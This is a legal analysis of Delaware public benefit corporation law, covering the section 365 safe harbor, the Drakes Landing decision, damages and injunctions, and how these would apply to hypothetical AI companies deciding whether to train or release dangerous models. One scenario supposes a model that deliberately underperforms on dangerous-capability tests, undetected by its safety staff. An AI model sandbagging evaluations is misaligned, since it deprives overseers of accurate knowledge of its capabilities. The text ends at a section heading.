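Cook saw an argument for applying enhanced scrutiny to this element when a board sells control, and an argument that doing so would defeat the purpose of a safe harbor. He left the question open because the plaintiffs had admitted that they could not show gross negligence, and he found that they had not shown unreasonableness either. A decision to train or release a model involves no sale of control, so a plaintiff would probably have to prove gross negligence.

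Cook reasoned that because PBC directors must consider more than stockholders' money, a plaintiff who calls them uninformed must plead that they failed to inform themselves "as to the three interests" in section 365(a). The MPower plaintiffs had complained only that Gordian should have searched harder for a better deal. Cook held that this was not enough because it concerned only the stockholders' financial interests.

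This passage can be read in two ways, and the difference could decide an AI case. Morrison Foerster thinks it suggests that a director could defend herself by showing that she had considered any one of the three interests. On that reading, the careless version of Birch's board would be safe, because its directors were well informed about the stockholders' money, even though they studied only the sales forecast and asked nothing about the hospitals. Cook's treatment of the MPower complaint gives this reading some support, because the plaintiffs alleged a failure on one interest and lost.

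The other reading is that a board must inform itself about all three interests and loses the safe harbor if it seriously fails on any of them. This fits the statute much better. Directors cannot balance an interest they know nothing about, and it would be odd if a rule meant to broaden what they consider protected them for considering only money. Morrison Foerster itself tells boards to consider and document every element, and Greco and Guarnera advise directors to take reasonable steps to learn about each. Cook was also discussing a standard he had not decided to apply, and the complaint before him ignored two of the interests. A later judge is therefore free to adopt this reading.

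In the meantime, a careful plaintiff would plead failures on all three interests wherever the facts allowed. That may be possible against Birch. A board that asks nothing about hospital attacks has also failed to learn about the lawsuits and lost customers that could follow, and those would cost the stockholders money.

**Sound judgment.** The safe harbor does not cover a decision that nobody of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Cook wrote that this condition "sounds in waste", an old doctrine covering transactions so lopsided that the company has in effect given its property away. The Court of Chancery had defined waste in almost the same words as this condition in *Glazer v. Zapata* (1993). Delaware judges call the standard extreme and rarely find it met. Borrowing from earlier cases, Cook wrote that the company would "literally have to get nothing whatsoever for what it gave". MPower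 got cash that it badly needed, so there was no waste.

If the condition means only waste, it is nearly useless against a dangerous launch. Waste compares what the company paid with what it got in return, and it doesn't count harm to strangers. Birch stood to lose about $2 billion in sales by waiting, so it clearly got something in return for launching.

But section 365(b) does not mention waste or an exchange. Suppose an AI model would earn a fortune but had a one in ten chance of causing a deadly epidemic. One could naturally say that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve its release, and section 365(a) requires the directors to weigh the interests of the people who might die. Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, calls the condition a "generously worded reasonableness test", which is looser than waste. Greco and Guarnera agree with Cook and describe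 the section as a statutory business judgment rule with an exception for waste.

Nobody argued the broader reading to Cook. The plaintiffs had not pleaded waste and did not answer the defendants' arguments about it. A later judge could adopt the broader reading and still agree that the MPower directors should have won. Even under that reading, directors would find the test very hard to fail, because a plaintiff would have to show that no sensible person would have voted yes. She could not show that when experts disagree about a model's risks, as they usually do.

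### Why "no balancing occurred" failed

The plaintiffs seem to have noticed what was missing from their case by the time they answered the motion to dismiss. In their brief, they argued that the committee had not balanced anything, since the record showed no balancing analysis, and that the directors therefore could not claim a safe harbor for balancing decisions.

Cook rejected this for two reasons. First, a plaintiff cannot add allegations to a complaint in a later brief. Second, the allegation was conclusory, meaning that it lacked specific supporting facts. The plaintiffs had reasoned that no balancing took place because no document showed any, which Cook called an improper attempt to shift their burden onto the defendants. He was unsympathetic to the excuse that they lacked the documents, because they could have requested the company's books and records under section 220 but had not.

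The complaint used the phrase "public benefit" once, by Morrison Foerster's count, to describe what kind of company MPower is. The plaintiffs alleged nothing about MPower's stated public benefit or about the people its conduct affects, such as the students who depend on its loans.

A better-prepared plaintiff can probably avoid this mistake by asking for the company's records first. Missing evidence proves little until she has them. If Birch's minutes and board papers covered a launch in detail but never mentioned hospitals, she could cite them in her complaint, and a judge could reasonably infer that the directors had ignored the subject.

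Lawyers for companies have drawn the same conclusion. Greco and Guarnera recommend that minutes and board materials reflect each of the three interests. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that often represents boards, warns that choosing the PBC form is "not a free pass" and advises directors to keep a clear record that they considered the relevant interests. Boards that take this advice will be harder to sue. Some may also make better decisions, since directors who must read about the people affected each time may occasionally be troubled by what they read. But a company could satisfy most lawyers with a few standard paragraphs, and nothing in Cook's opinion would let a judge weigh how seriously the directors had taken them.

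### Holding and aside

Strictly, a decision is authority only for the points the judge needed to reach the result. *Drakes Landing* therefore establishes only a narrow point, that Section 365(b) protects directors who are admittedly disinterested and not grossly negligent when the plaintiffs allege only a poor search for a better price and make no claim about balancing or waste.

It is harder to say whether the conclusion about *Revlon* is a holding. Cook presented it as the answer to the main question in the case, and Greco and Guarnera call it a holding. Morrison Foerster points out that the court did not rely on it and that it will not bind future courts. The firm's logic seems right, because the safe harbor would have led to the same result however Cook had answered. Other judges will probably still follow him, since a duty to consider only the price is hard to reconcile with section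 365(a). The Delaware Supreme Court, whose rulings bind the Court of Chancery, does not appear to have considered the balancing duty.

Cook's discussion of "PBC" enhanced scrutiny is plainly an aside, and so is everything he wrote about the defendants' alternative arguments. He would "almost certainly" have dismissed the claim under section 144 too, whose 2025 version protects transactions that disinterested directors approve in good faith and without gross negligence. He thought the exculpation clause in MPower's charter would also have protected the committee members from damages. The plaintiffs needed to show bad faith to overcome either defense.

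The remark in Cook's opinion most useful to a future plaintiff is that she could conceivably plead bad faith, not just carelessness, by alleging that the directors "utterly failed to attempt to" balance the three interests. He adapted the phrase from *Lyondell*, where the Delaware Supreme Court used it about directors who make no effort to get a good price. He immediately qualified the remark by citing section 365(c), which usually keeps a failure to balance from counting as bad faith for the purposes of exculpation. The defendants had not raised that section, so he took it no further.

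The claim against the hedge funds failed along with the claim against the committee, because the funds could not have helped the directors breach a duty if the directors had breached none. In footnote 116, the court also contrasted the safe harbor's wording with that of section 144, which expressly bars equitable relief such as an injunction.

### In what sense it is the first

Accounts differ on how novel *Drakes Landing* was. Cook said only that how *Revlon* applies to a PBC's board was an issue of first impression. Morrison Foerster calls the case the first Chancery decision to address the balancing test in a change of control. Greco and Guarnera add "in a written decision", which is sensible because Delaware judges often rule from the bench. Simmerman and colleagues make the broadest claim, that there had been no direct case law guidance on PBCs before the case. Weil wrote only that case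 law on the duties of PBC directors and officers "has remained scarce".

These descriptions can be reconciled. *Drakes Landing* appears to be the first written decision in which a Delaware judge interpreted PBC directors' duties under section 365 and applied the safe harbor to an actual board. But Cook did not decide whether the board had struck a lawful balance. It is also doubtful that the case was a balancing suit. The stockholders sued because they wanted a better price, and the defendants raised the balancing duty to show that price was not the only consideration. No court seems to have ruled yet on a stockholder suit alleging that a PBC neglected the public.

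Other states offer little more guidance. About forty have some version of the benefit corporation, and Maryland's, the oldest, dates from 2010. California's code, as published on FindLaw, lets people with standing bring a "benefit enforcement proceeding" but bars money damages against a company for failing to create the promised benefit. There seem to be no reported rulings in such proceedings.

### Why there are so few cases

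Cases are scarce even though Delaware has many PBCs. *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026) reports more than 6,000 in the state's business registrations by the end of 2024, about 1% of the corporations formed there since 2013. A large majority have never had public stockholders. Dammann found only nineteen that had ever been listed by the end of 2023, excluding shell companies that exist only to buy another business. The first, the education company Laureate, went public in 2017. Weil counts nearly two dozen that are trading or plan to trade soon.

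Listing a company's shares exposes it to suits by outside investors. Anyone can buy the shares, lawyers watch for bad news, and plaintiffs need only $2 million in stock to sue. A private company's stockholders are mostly founders, employees and venture investors, who chose one another and can often settle disputes out of court.

Those venture investors also tend to be friendly to the PBC form. Chen and Mezzanotti found that 11.2% of PBC startups raised venture capital within three years of their founding, against 5.6% of all Delaware startups. Funds with stated social aims were much more likely to invest in them. Among companies that both converted to PBCs and raised venture capital, nearly 80% converted after the first investment, and venture investors usually have the power to veto such a change. Investors who agreed to the mission and can block major decisions have little reason to sue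 over it.

In MPower, that influence was not enough. Holders of more than half the stock objected in writing, but the committee went ahead anyway. A group of stockholders with nearly 30% later sued over dilution, which was costing them a great deal of money, rather than over the mission.

The ownership threshold keeps small holders from suing, but it doesn't explain why funds that own 10% or 20% of a private PBC have not sued either. Stockholders who care mainly about money have an easier remedy than a lawsuit. Since 2020, holders of a simple majority of the outstanding shares have been able to turn a PBC back into an ordinary corporation if the board agrees. Dammann found that only four of the nineteen listed companies had charters that required a larger vote.

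Another question is who would pay for a suit. Stockholders' lawyers usually work without a fee unless they win, and then take a share of the money they recover or ask the court to make the company pay them. Dammann observes that a board's failure to protect the public benefit often causes stockholders no financial loss, so there may be no damages to share. He compared seventeen of the nineteen PBC charters with those of 340 similar ordinary corporations, and every charter in both groups had a clause protecting directors from liability for damages. None of the nineteen PBC charters included anything to help plaintiffs, such as a promise to reimburse the legal costs of stockholders who sued to enforce the mission, although Dammann believes Delaware law would allow such a promise.

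A plaintiff's lawyer can sometimes be paid without winning damages. Facebook paid towards the legal fees of the stockholders who had challenged its stock plan, though they won no money for themselves. But those stockholders had protected their own voting power. To collect fees for stopping a profitable AI model, a lawyer would have to persuade a judge that the order had benefited the company or its stockholders, when the people who gained most might own no stock. This difficulty is probably the most important reason for the lack of case law, because it applies to private and listed companies alike. It would also discourage a suit over AI risk more than most others, since preparing one would require expensive technical experts as well as lawyers.

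## Does the law that protects directors also rule out an injunction?

The law rules out an injunction only when the directors meet the conditions of the section 365(b) safe harbor. Directors who meet them have broken no duty, so a judge has nothing to enjoin. Outside the safe harbor, nothing in Delaware's corporation law forbids an injunction over a failure to balance. An injunction is then usually the main remedy left, because other provisions protect directors without a conflict of interest from paying damages. No court appears to have granted or refused an injunction on this ground, so this answer rests on the wording of the statute and a footnote in *Drakes Landing*.

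### What each protection takes away

Section 102(b)(7), in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter I. Formation*, lets a charter include an exculpation clause, which can eliminate directors' personal liability only for "monetary damages". The clause cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, a knowing violation of the law, or a transaction from which the director improperly benefited. Charters can protect senior officers in the same way, except that an officer can still owe damages in a derivative suit.

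A careless director with this protection has still breached the duty of care, but she does not have to pay damages. The law firm Mintz (2022), writing about the clauses for officers, noted that courts can still issue injunctions and undo transactions. It also warned that stockholders may have no real remedy if they learn of a decision only after the company has acted on it. This is a serious problem with AI because a company can train a model for months without announcing it.

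In *Malpiede v. Townson* (2001), stockholders of Frederick's of Hollywood sued its directors over how they had sold the company. The charter had an exculpation clause, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal. The introduction to the case in an online H2O casebook explains that a court should dismiss a case if it has no remedy to give. A stockholder who wants an injunction must therefore ask for it while there is still something to stop.

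Section 144 is a separate safe harbor for deals in which insiders have a personal interest. It usually applies if disinterested directors or disinterested stockholders approve the deal, or if the deal is fair to the company and its stockholders. When the safe harbor applies, the Delaware Code bars both "equitable relief", which includes injunctions, and damages against a director or officer.

Despite this bar, a stockholder can still seek equitable relief if the deal broke the procedures in the corporation law, the company's charter or bylaws, or a government order. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware’s Revised DGCL § 144* (2026) calls this an "equity catch-all" and suggests the drafters had in mind doubts about whether the new limits were constitutional.

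Section 144 applies to PBCs as well as ordinary corporations, as Greco and Guarnera point out, but it will rarely matter to a stop order because releasing a model to the public is not a deal with a director. It might matter if Birch licensed its model to a company in which a Birch director had a large stake.

Under Section 365(b) of the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, a director whose balancing decision meets the conditions "will be deemed to satisfy" her fiduciary duties to the stockholders and the corporation. She needs no charter clause or special vote. The provision concerns the duty itself and does not mention damages, injunctions or any other remedy.

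### Footnote 116

The footnote concerns the aiding and abetting claim against MPower's two hedge funds. For such a claim, the plaintiff must show that a fiduciary breached a duty, that the outsider knowingly took part, and that damage resulted. In *RBC Capital Markets v. Jervis* (2015), the Delaware Supreme Court held that an exculpation clause protecting directors from damages did not protect a bank that had aided their breach.

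If the section 365(b) safe harbor worked like an exculpation clause, the claim against the funds might have survived even though the claim against the committee failed. Cook explained in footnote 116 why the safe harbor works differently. Sections 102(b)(7) and 144 limit what a plaintiff can obtain from a director, so there may still be a breach that an outsider aided. Section 365(b) deems the director's duties satisfied, so there is no breach to aid. Glover and Korn (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors*, read the footnote the same way and add that a claim against an outsider for its own misconduct might survive.

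The same reasoning defeats a request for an injunction, because in a fiduciary case an injunction is a remedy for a breach that has happened or is about to happen. If Birch's board read the reports on hospital attacks, questioned the staff and voted to launch, a stockholder who asked the court to hold the model back for three months would have no breach to point to. The judge would deny the request without considering how much harm the launch might do.

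Cook did not apply this reasoning to injunctions because the plaintiffs had dropped their request for one. We can therefore only infer what footnote 116 means for a stop order, though the inference is fairly safe.

A plaintiff could argue that the legislature meant section 365(b) only to clear directors of blame, leaving judges free to stop the company. Section 365(b) does not mention "equitable relief", the term the legislature used in section 144 to protect directors from injunctions. But section 365(b) dates from 2013 and the bar in section 144 from 2025, so the later wording is weak evidence of what the legislature meant in 2013. Section 102(b)(7) is a better comparison because it dates from 1986. The drafters of section 365(b) could have copied that section's limit to monetary damages, but they chose broader words.

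Enhanced scrutiny gives the plaintiff a slightly better argument. At an ordinary corporation, a judge applying it can intervene against unreasonable conduct even if the directors honestly believed they were acting properly. Cook quotes a 2020 decision, *USG*, which describes the *Revlon* standard of review as applying mainly outside damages cases. If a later court adopts "PBC" enhanced scrutiny, a plaintiff could argue that it is a test for injunctions and that the safe harbor only determines whether anyone is at fault. Glover and Korn think the safe harbor may defeat a challenge even where the test applies. The question is more likely to arise from the sale of a PBC than from a model launch.

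### When the safe harbor fails

A director who loses the safe harbor has not necessarily breached a duty. Section 365(b) describes one way to satisfy the duties, so the plaintiff must still show that the board failed to balance. Often the same facts will show both the loss of the safe harbor and the breach, as they would if Birch's directors had read only the sales forecast.

The plaintiff's remedy depends mostly on section 365(c). That section usually keeps a failure to balance from counting as bad faith or disloyalty, so directors without a conflict of interest will normally pay no damages, even if they never considered the public.

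This protection may have a small gap. Section 102(b)(7) also bars exculpation for "intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of law", and section 365(c) does not mention those. Suppose Birch's lawyers told the directors that section 365(a) required them to consider the hospitals, and the directors refused on the record. A stockholder could argue that they knowingly violated the law and owe damages. The directors would reply that a knowing violation is just a kind of bad faith, which section 365(c) has ruled out. Their reading would better serve the purpose of section 365(c), but no court has considered the point.

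Section 365(c) applies only "for the purposes of" exculpation and of section 145, which lets a company pay its directors' legal costs, so it has no effect on injunctions. A judge deciding whether to stop a launch could still treat a complete failure to balance as a breach, and even as bad faith.

Practitioners reached this conclusion long before *Drakes Landing*. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo (2020), in *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*, a practice note from the Delaware law firm Morris Nichols, write that a plaintiff might claim that the directors had stopped pursuing one of the three interests, or had made a trade-off that no rational person would make. Without a traditional conflict of interest, they write, she would "have to seek injunctive relief rather than monetary damages."

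Alexander (2016), in *The Public Benefit Corporation Guidebook*, used nearly the same words. He wrote the book with the same firm, so the two sources amount to one opinion, but he also helped draft the statute. When he wrote, a PBC needed a special charter clause to get the protection that section 365(c) has given automatically since 2020. That change made damages harder to obtain, so injunctions now matter more.

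The table shows which remedies are possible, assuming the charter has an exculpation clause and does not alter section 365(c). "Possible" means the law does not rule the remedy out, but the plaintiff still has to prove her case.

| The directors | Safe harbor | Damages | Injunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict, informed, defensible decision | Holds | No | No |
| No conflict, uninformed | Fails | No | Possible |
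| No conflict, informed, decision nobody sensible would approve | Fails | Not for failing to balance; perhaps for waste | Possible |
| Conflict, informed | Fails | Possible, unless section 144 applies | Possible, unless section 144 applies |
| Conflict, uninformed | Fails | Possible | Possible |

The entry on waste is uncertain because section 365(c) covers only a failure to balance. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo note that an irrational decision tends to show bad faith, which a charter cannot excuse. A plaintiff who proved that the company had given its property away might therefore recover money for waste, but a reckless yet profitable launch would not qualify.

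The table also treats the board as a unit, but section 365(b) protects directors individually, while a stop order would bind the whole company. Suppose one of Birch's seven directors owns much of a start-up that depends on the new model, and the other six are informed and have no such stake. A judge might find that the director with the stake breached her duty. The judge would then be unlikely to overturn a decision that the six protected directors also made, unless she had misled them or dominated the discussion.

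Section 365(c) is also unclear about whose conflict counts. Cook wondered whether "absence of a conflict of interest" refers only to the directors who made the decision or to the entire board, and Glover and Korn point out that the statute does not specify. If any director's conflict were enough, Birch's six other directors could lose their automatic protection from damages because of a colleague's investment. They would still have the safe harbor if they were informed, and neither reading would affect a request for an injunction.

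An injunction costs the directors little personally. Section 145(b) lets a company pay its directors' legal expenses in a derivative suit if they acted in good faith, and section 365(c) also prevents a failure to balance from counting as bad faith for that purpose. So the prospect of a suit will not make many directors more cautious. But a judge who would hesitate to bankrupt a careless director might be slightly more willing to order a company to wait.

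Delaware judges still block decisions that a committee of directors has approved. In October 2026 the Court of Chancery barred the internet company Cloudflare from carrying out a recapitalization, a change to its stock structure meant to preserve its co-founders' voting control. The court found a reasonable chance that stockholders would prove that a special committee had acted to appease the founders, according to Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*. Laster, the judge who also decided the Meta case, has sent his ruling to the Delaware Supreme Court, according to Tian (2026), in *Cloudflare’s appeal won’t fix what’s broken in Delaware’s Chancery Court*.

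The Cloudflare dispute concerned voting power, which Delaware courts protect more closely than they do product decisions. But it suggests that a plaintiff might challenge the approval of an AI launch by looking for evidence that the directors were trying to please someone, such as a founder or a large investor. That would undermine their claim to be disinterested.

### Could a stockholder sue the company instead of its directors?

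The safe harbor covers only directors' "fiduciary duties". Section 362(a) sets a broader rule for how a PBC "shall be managed", and it does not mention directors. A stockholder might therefore sue only the company, concede that all the directors had satisfied their fiduciary duties, and ask the court to make the company obey the statute.

Ordinary corporate law gives this some support. Good faith does not excuse a violation of the corporation law or the charter. If directors issue stock that the charter does not authorize, a court can undo the issuance however careful they were. The plaintiff in *Grimes* similarly relied on section 141(a) to claim that the board had signed away its statutory authority. The exceptions in section 144 also treat compliance with the corporation law as separate from fiduciary duty.

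The wording of section 365(b) also helps her a little. Its first half, which says directors owe no duty to people interested in the public benefit, cites section 362(a) by number. The second half, which contains the safe harbor, cites only the balancing requirement in section 365(a). She would argue that the drafters left section 362(a) out of the safe harbor on purpose.

The arguments on the other side are stronger. A company acts through people, and section 141(a) puts those people under the board, so a command about how the company "shall be managed" is most naturally read as a command to the board. In a footnote, Cook quotes Strine, the former chief justice, as observing that the general provision in section 362(a) "is matched by a more specific one" about directors' duties. On that view, the two sections impose one duty, and the safe harbor limits it.

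A separate claim under section 362(a) would also let stockholders avoid the ownership threshold. Section 367 applies that threshold to suits to enforce "the balancing requirement of § 365(a)". If section 362(a) supported its own suit, the owner of a single share could bring it. The legislature extended the threshold to every type of action in 2020, and it is hard to believe that it meant to let stockholders avoid the threshold so easily.

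Alexander calls the suit authorized by section 367 the "sole mechanism" for enforcing the balancing duty. Delaware Lawyer's *Peaceful Coexistence?* (2022) likewise describes enforcement as a matter for stockholders who hold enough stock. Alexander also recalls that members of the state bar committee that wrote the law at first agreed that laws and regulations were a better way to protect society than changes to corporate governance. A drafter's later account does not bind a court, but people with that view probably did not intend judges to strike the balance themselves.

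No court has decided whether section 362(a) is enforceable on its own. Cook cited it only in the footnote, alongside section 365(a). The argument would also help plaintiffs less than it first appears. A plaintiff needs it most when the directors were informed and disinterested, because otherwise the safe harbor fails anyway. The judge would then have to hold that a company had failed to balance although its directors had considered everything they should. The statute does not set weights for the three interests, so most judges would probably defer to the board, which would in effect restore the business judgment rule.

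A stockholder could instead ask for an injunction under Section 124 of the corporation law, which covers acts beyond the company's powers. This seems unlikely to work, because training and releasing models is what an AI company exists to do.

The separate command in section 362(a) could be more useful when managers act without the board. Suppose Birch's chief executive releases the model on her own authority and the directors read about it in the news. The directors made no decision for section 365(b) to protect. That section doesn't protect the chief executive as an officer, because it mentions only directors, but section 365(a) doesn't impose the balancing duty on officers either. Section 362(a) covers how the company "shall be managed", whoever manages it. A stockholder could ask the court to suspend the release until the board had considered it. A judge might find that order much easier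 to grant than one requiring a particular outcome, though the board could then meet within days and approve the release.

### A board that chooses to pause

Alder, the company that waited, gave up about $2 billion in sales to spend three more months on safeguards. A stockholder who cared only about returns could sue its directors, and the same rules would protect them. Section 365(b) applies to any decision that involves the balancing duty, whichever interest the directors favor. The plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* sued over their own money, and the safe harbor defeated their claims.

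Section 367 would also apply to the stockholder's suit. If she claims that the directors gave her financial interests too little weight, she is suing to enforce the balancing duty and must own enough stock to do so.

Directors of an ordinary corporation have less freedom. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), which Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo cite, the Court of Chancery struck down a defense that the founders of the classified-advertising site Craigslist had adopted against a takeover by eBay, a minority stockholder. The founders argued that the defense would preserve the site's culture of public service, but the court ruled that directors of a for-profit company could not pursue a policy that openly set aside stockholder value.

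The board of an ordinary corporation could still defend a three-month delay like Alder's as good for the company in the long run. The PBC form matters more for a longer or more expensive pause, when the directors cannot honestly claim that waiting will be profitable.

Alder's directors still have to consider their stockholders' financial interests. A board that stopped a $2 billion launch without asking what the delay would cost would be as uninformed about its stockholders as the careless version of Birch's board was about hospitals. Both Alexander and the Morris Nichols note list failure to pursue stockholder return as a ground for a suit. A company that stopped trying to earn anything would be in serious legal trouble, although its directors would probably still avoid damages.

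Protection from damages matters more to a board that pauses than to one that launches. Birch may have no loss to recover after a profitable launch, but Alder's loss is easy to state, and a stockholder could sue derivatively to make the directors pay the company $2 billion. Exculpation and section 365(c) rule out that award even if the board handled the decision badly, so long as there was no conflict of interest.

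That leaves an injunction ordering Alder to release the model. Courts are more reluctant to order a company to act than to order it not to, and they usually require a clear right to the order. The three months would probably be over before a judge could rule. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next large training run would be over even sooner. Its directors would be protected from a suit for lost profits if they were disinterested and had informed themselves about the cost as well as the danger.

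## What would plaintiffs have to prove, and what could a court order?

A stockholder's best chance of winning is to show that the directors never considered the danger to the public. The court would then most likely order a short pause while they consider it, after which they could approve the same work again. To get an order forbidding the work outright, she would have to prove that the directors broke a law or the charter, or that no sensible person could have voted as they did.

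Birch, the imaginary company that launched its last model without extra safeguards, now wants to train a larger one. Its safety staff have noticed that the current model sometimes does worse than it can on tests of dangerous skills. They can't reliably detect this, and they expect it to happen more often in a larger model. They therefore could not rely on a clean test result to rule out that the new model could help somebody make a biological weapon. They write a twelve-page report that advises waiting until they have a better test. They think developing one will take about six months, but they aren't sure they can do it. The training run would last 120 days and use $3 billion of computing power, which Birch rents from a cloud company. Birch's seven directors approve it.

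A stockholder who has owned $3 million of Birch's listed stock for years reads about the report in a newspaper and sues. She owns enough to bring a balancing suit, but its outcome depends on what the board did.

### The board never weighed the danger

Suppose the directors' papers for the meeting contained a budget, a schedule and a sales forecast, but nothing from the safety staff. Even if the directors did not ignore the public entirely, a plaintiff may only have to show, according to Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, that they pursued an interest so weakly that they must have been consciously disregarding it.

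Birch would reply that a company that disregarded the public would not employ 200 safety researchers and publish their work, as Birch does. That reply is strong against a claim that Birch has abandoned its stated public benefit but weak against a claim about this training run, because the safe harbor applies to a director's "decision", and a board that took the public's interests seriously one year could neglect them the following March.

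Besides the minutes and board papers, her best evidence would be when each director received the report and how long the board discussed it. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company in about two hours, after a twenty-minute presentation and without seeing any documents. Birch's directors would look similar if they had approved the run in the last ten minutes of a long meeting.

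She cannot win just by showing that the directors had no solution to the problem. In 2014 a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery faulted the directors of C&J Energy, an oilfield services company, for lacking "impeccable knowledge" of the company's value. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed, repeating that directors' decisions must be reasonable, "not perfect". Birch's directors may approve a run whose dangers nobody fully understands, provided they have tried to learn what their own staff know.

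The case gets harder if the directors did discuss the report, but only as a threat to Birch. Suppose the minutes record questions about lawsuits, insurance and the share price, but none about what might happen to people outside the company. The directors have then informed themselves only about the stockholders' financial interests. A judge might infer that directors who worried about lawsuits had also considered the people who would sue. That seems too generous, because a disaster can hurt many people who could never prove that Birch's model caused the harm, and they would cost Birch nothing.

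Managers might also have kept the report from the board. The directors would then be uninformed through no fault of their own, but a court can still set aside their decision. In *Mills v. Macmillan* (1989), the managers of a publishing company secretly passed information about the bidding to the buyer they favored. The Delaware Supreme Court held that a board's decision loses its usual protection when people who will gain from it deceive the board. Birch's stockholder would have to show who stopped the report and what they stood to gain, perhaps with only the newspaper story as evidence.

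Finally, the chief executive may have started the run herself, under a company rule that lets her sign computing contracts. The safe harbor does not protect directors who made no decision, and the Delaware Supreme Court said in *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984) that the business judgment rule does not help directors who abdicated their role or failed to act without consciously deciding not to. Birch's directors would point to decisions such as adopting the rule and approving the annual budget, and a judge might accept those. But if the board delegated the power before anyone knew about the danger, it is hard to say that the directors were informed about it.

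If the board was passive, she could also claim that the directors failed in their duty of oversight. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let such a claim go forward against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Blue Bell's board had no committee or regular process for food safety. An oversight claim rests on the duty of loyalty, so a stockholder with one share can bring it. But Blue Bell had to comply with food safety laws, and Delaware judges have been much less willing to hold directors responsible for failing to oversee ordinary business risk. If no law restricts the training run, Birch would call the danger a business risk, and the stockholder would be left with a balancing claim.

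### A majority of the directors had a conflict

If four of Birch's seven directors had a conflict of interest, the decision would lack the support of a disinterested majority. But under section 365(c) of the Delaware Code, owning company stock, the most obvious source of conflict, counts as a conflict only if it would be one at an ordinary corporation.

Judges usually find it reassuring when a director of an ordinary corporation owns its stock. In *C&J Energy*, the Delaware Supreme Court noted that one director worked for a firm that owned 10% of the company, and thought that firm unlikely to support a deal that would hurt its own investment. This reasoning makes sense when the worry is that directors will neglect the stockholders. At Birch, the worry is that directors will put the stockholders' money ahead of other people's safety, and a director with $900 million of Birch stock has a strong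 reason to do so. The legislature chose to treat her as neutral anyway. The rule has a practical justification. Most companies pay their directors partly in stock, so without it few PBC boards could use the safe harbor after choosing money over the public.

Stock can still create a conflict if it pays off differently from other stockholders' shares. In *Trados* (2013), the directors whom venture funds had put on a software company's board approved a sale that gave the funds' preferred stock most of the price and the common stock nothing. The Court of Chancery found that those directors had a conflict but held that the deal was fair.

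Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo explain that a director is interested if she has a personal financial stake in the outcome, receives a benefit that matters to her and that other stockholders do not get, or is subject to an influence that conflicts with the company's interests. The table applies these tests to Birch's board.

| Birch director | Conflict over the training run? |
|---|---|
| The founder, who owns $900 million of common stock | No |
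| A partner in a venture fund that owns 8% and chose her for the board | No, unless something else ties her to the outcome |
| A retired general who believes that the country must have the model first | No |
| The chief executive of the cloud company that will receive the $3 billion | Yes |
| A consultant who earns $40 million when the run finishes | Yes, if the sum matters to her |
| An investor with most of her wealth in a start-up that needs the new model | Probably |
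| A lawyer whose firm lives on fees from the cloud company | Probably, because she is not independent of the cloud company's chief executive |

The stockholder can point to conflicts for four of the seven directors, a bare majority. If a judge accepted the lawyer's assurance that she could vote against an important client, only three directors would have conflicts, and Birch would argue that the other four had made a valid decision.

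Evidence of conflicts is easier to find than evidence of what directors thought. Listed companies disclose many of their dealings with directors, and stockholders can request directors' independence questionnaires under the 2025 version of section 220.

Proving the conflicts would get her past the safe harbor, but the review that follows is poorly suited to AI risk. Under entire fairness, the defendants would usually have to show that they had dealt fairly and that $3 billion was a fair price for the computing power. Birch might prove that the price was a bargain, but that would not address the risk of biological weapons.

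If she complains only that the directors steered business to a colleague, her claim is an ordinary loyalty claim, which any stockholder can bring. If she uses the conflicts to defeat the safe harbor and then argues that the board neglected the public, it is a balancing claim and section 367 applies. The directors can also repair this breach easily by having the three with no ties to the run form a committee, hire their own advisers and vote again.

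### Nobody sensible would have approved

Suppose that no director has a conflict. All seven read the report, question the safety staff for three hours and vote to go ahead. The stockholder must argue that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved the run. If that condition means only waste, as Cook thought, she loses at once, because Birch will get a valuable model for its $3 billion. A judge who read the condition more broadly could also consider the people at risk.

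Even then, she would probably lose because experts disagree. Birch's chief scientist thinks the staff are wrong about larger models, and one of the two outside professors the board consulted agrees with him. Section 141(e) of the corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on officers, or on experts the company chose with reasonable care. The directors need a credible adviser who supports their vote, but they don't have to follow the majority of experts or the most worried ones. A company that employs hundreds of researchers can usually find such an adviser without acting in bad faith.

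Numbers would help her only in extreme cases. Suppose Birch is worth $200 billion, a successful run would add $20 billion, and a disaster would wipe the company out. If *p* is the probability of a disaster, the run makes money for stockholders on average when 20(1 − *p*) is greater than 200*p*, which means *p* is below about 9%. If the safety staff put the risk at 15%, the directors have approved a run that loses money for stockholders on average, and she can challenge it without asking a judge to weigh lives against profits.

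At a 3% risk, the stockholders gain on average, because they cannot lose more than the $200 billion their company is worth, however many people die. The balancing duty ought to matter most when the company gains and everyone else bears the danger. But the directors can cite the chief scientist's estimate of one in a thousand. To rule against them, a judge who is not an expert would have to reject that figure completely, not just prefer another.

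Birch's directors would also argue that stopping only puts rivals ahead. If Alder or a foreign company will train a similar model anyway, waiting protects nobody, and the public may be worse off if the rival is less careful. This argument fits the statute well because it lets directors claim that one decision serves both the stockholders and the public.

The argument's premises are open to question. Birch's own staff have just reported that they cannot measure what their models can do, so Birch would not obviously be the safer leader. A rival might also slow down if Birch did. Every company in the race can make the same argument, so if courts always accepted it, the sound-judgment condition would have almost no effect on AI development. A stockholder could persuade a judge of all this and still lose, because she has to show that no sensible person could believe the argument, and many sensible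 people believe it.

A plaintiff would have the strongest case against a board that went ahead against the unanimous advice of its advisers and either recorded no reason or recorded one that the directors' emails show they did not believe. That evidence would also suggest bad faith, and a judge would probably prefer to describe the case that way.

This is a balancing claim if she relies on the danger to the public. If she argues only that Birch wasted its money, it is an ordinary waste claim, and she needs to own only one share to bring it.

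### The directors knowingly broke a law or the charter

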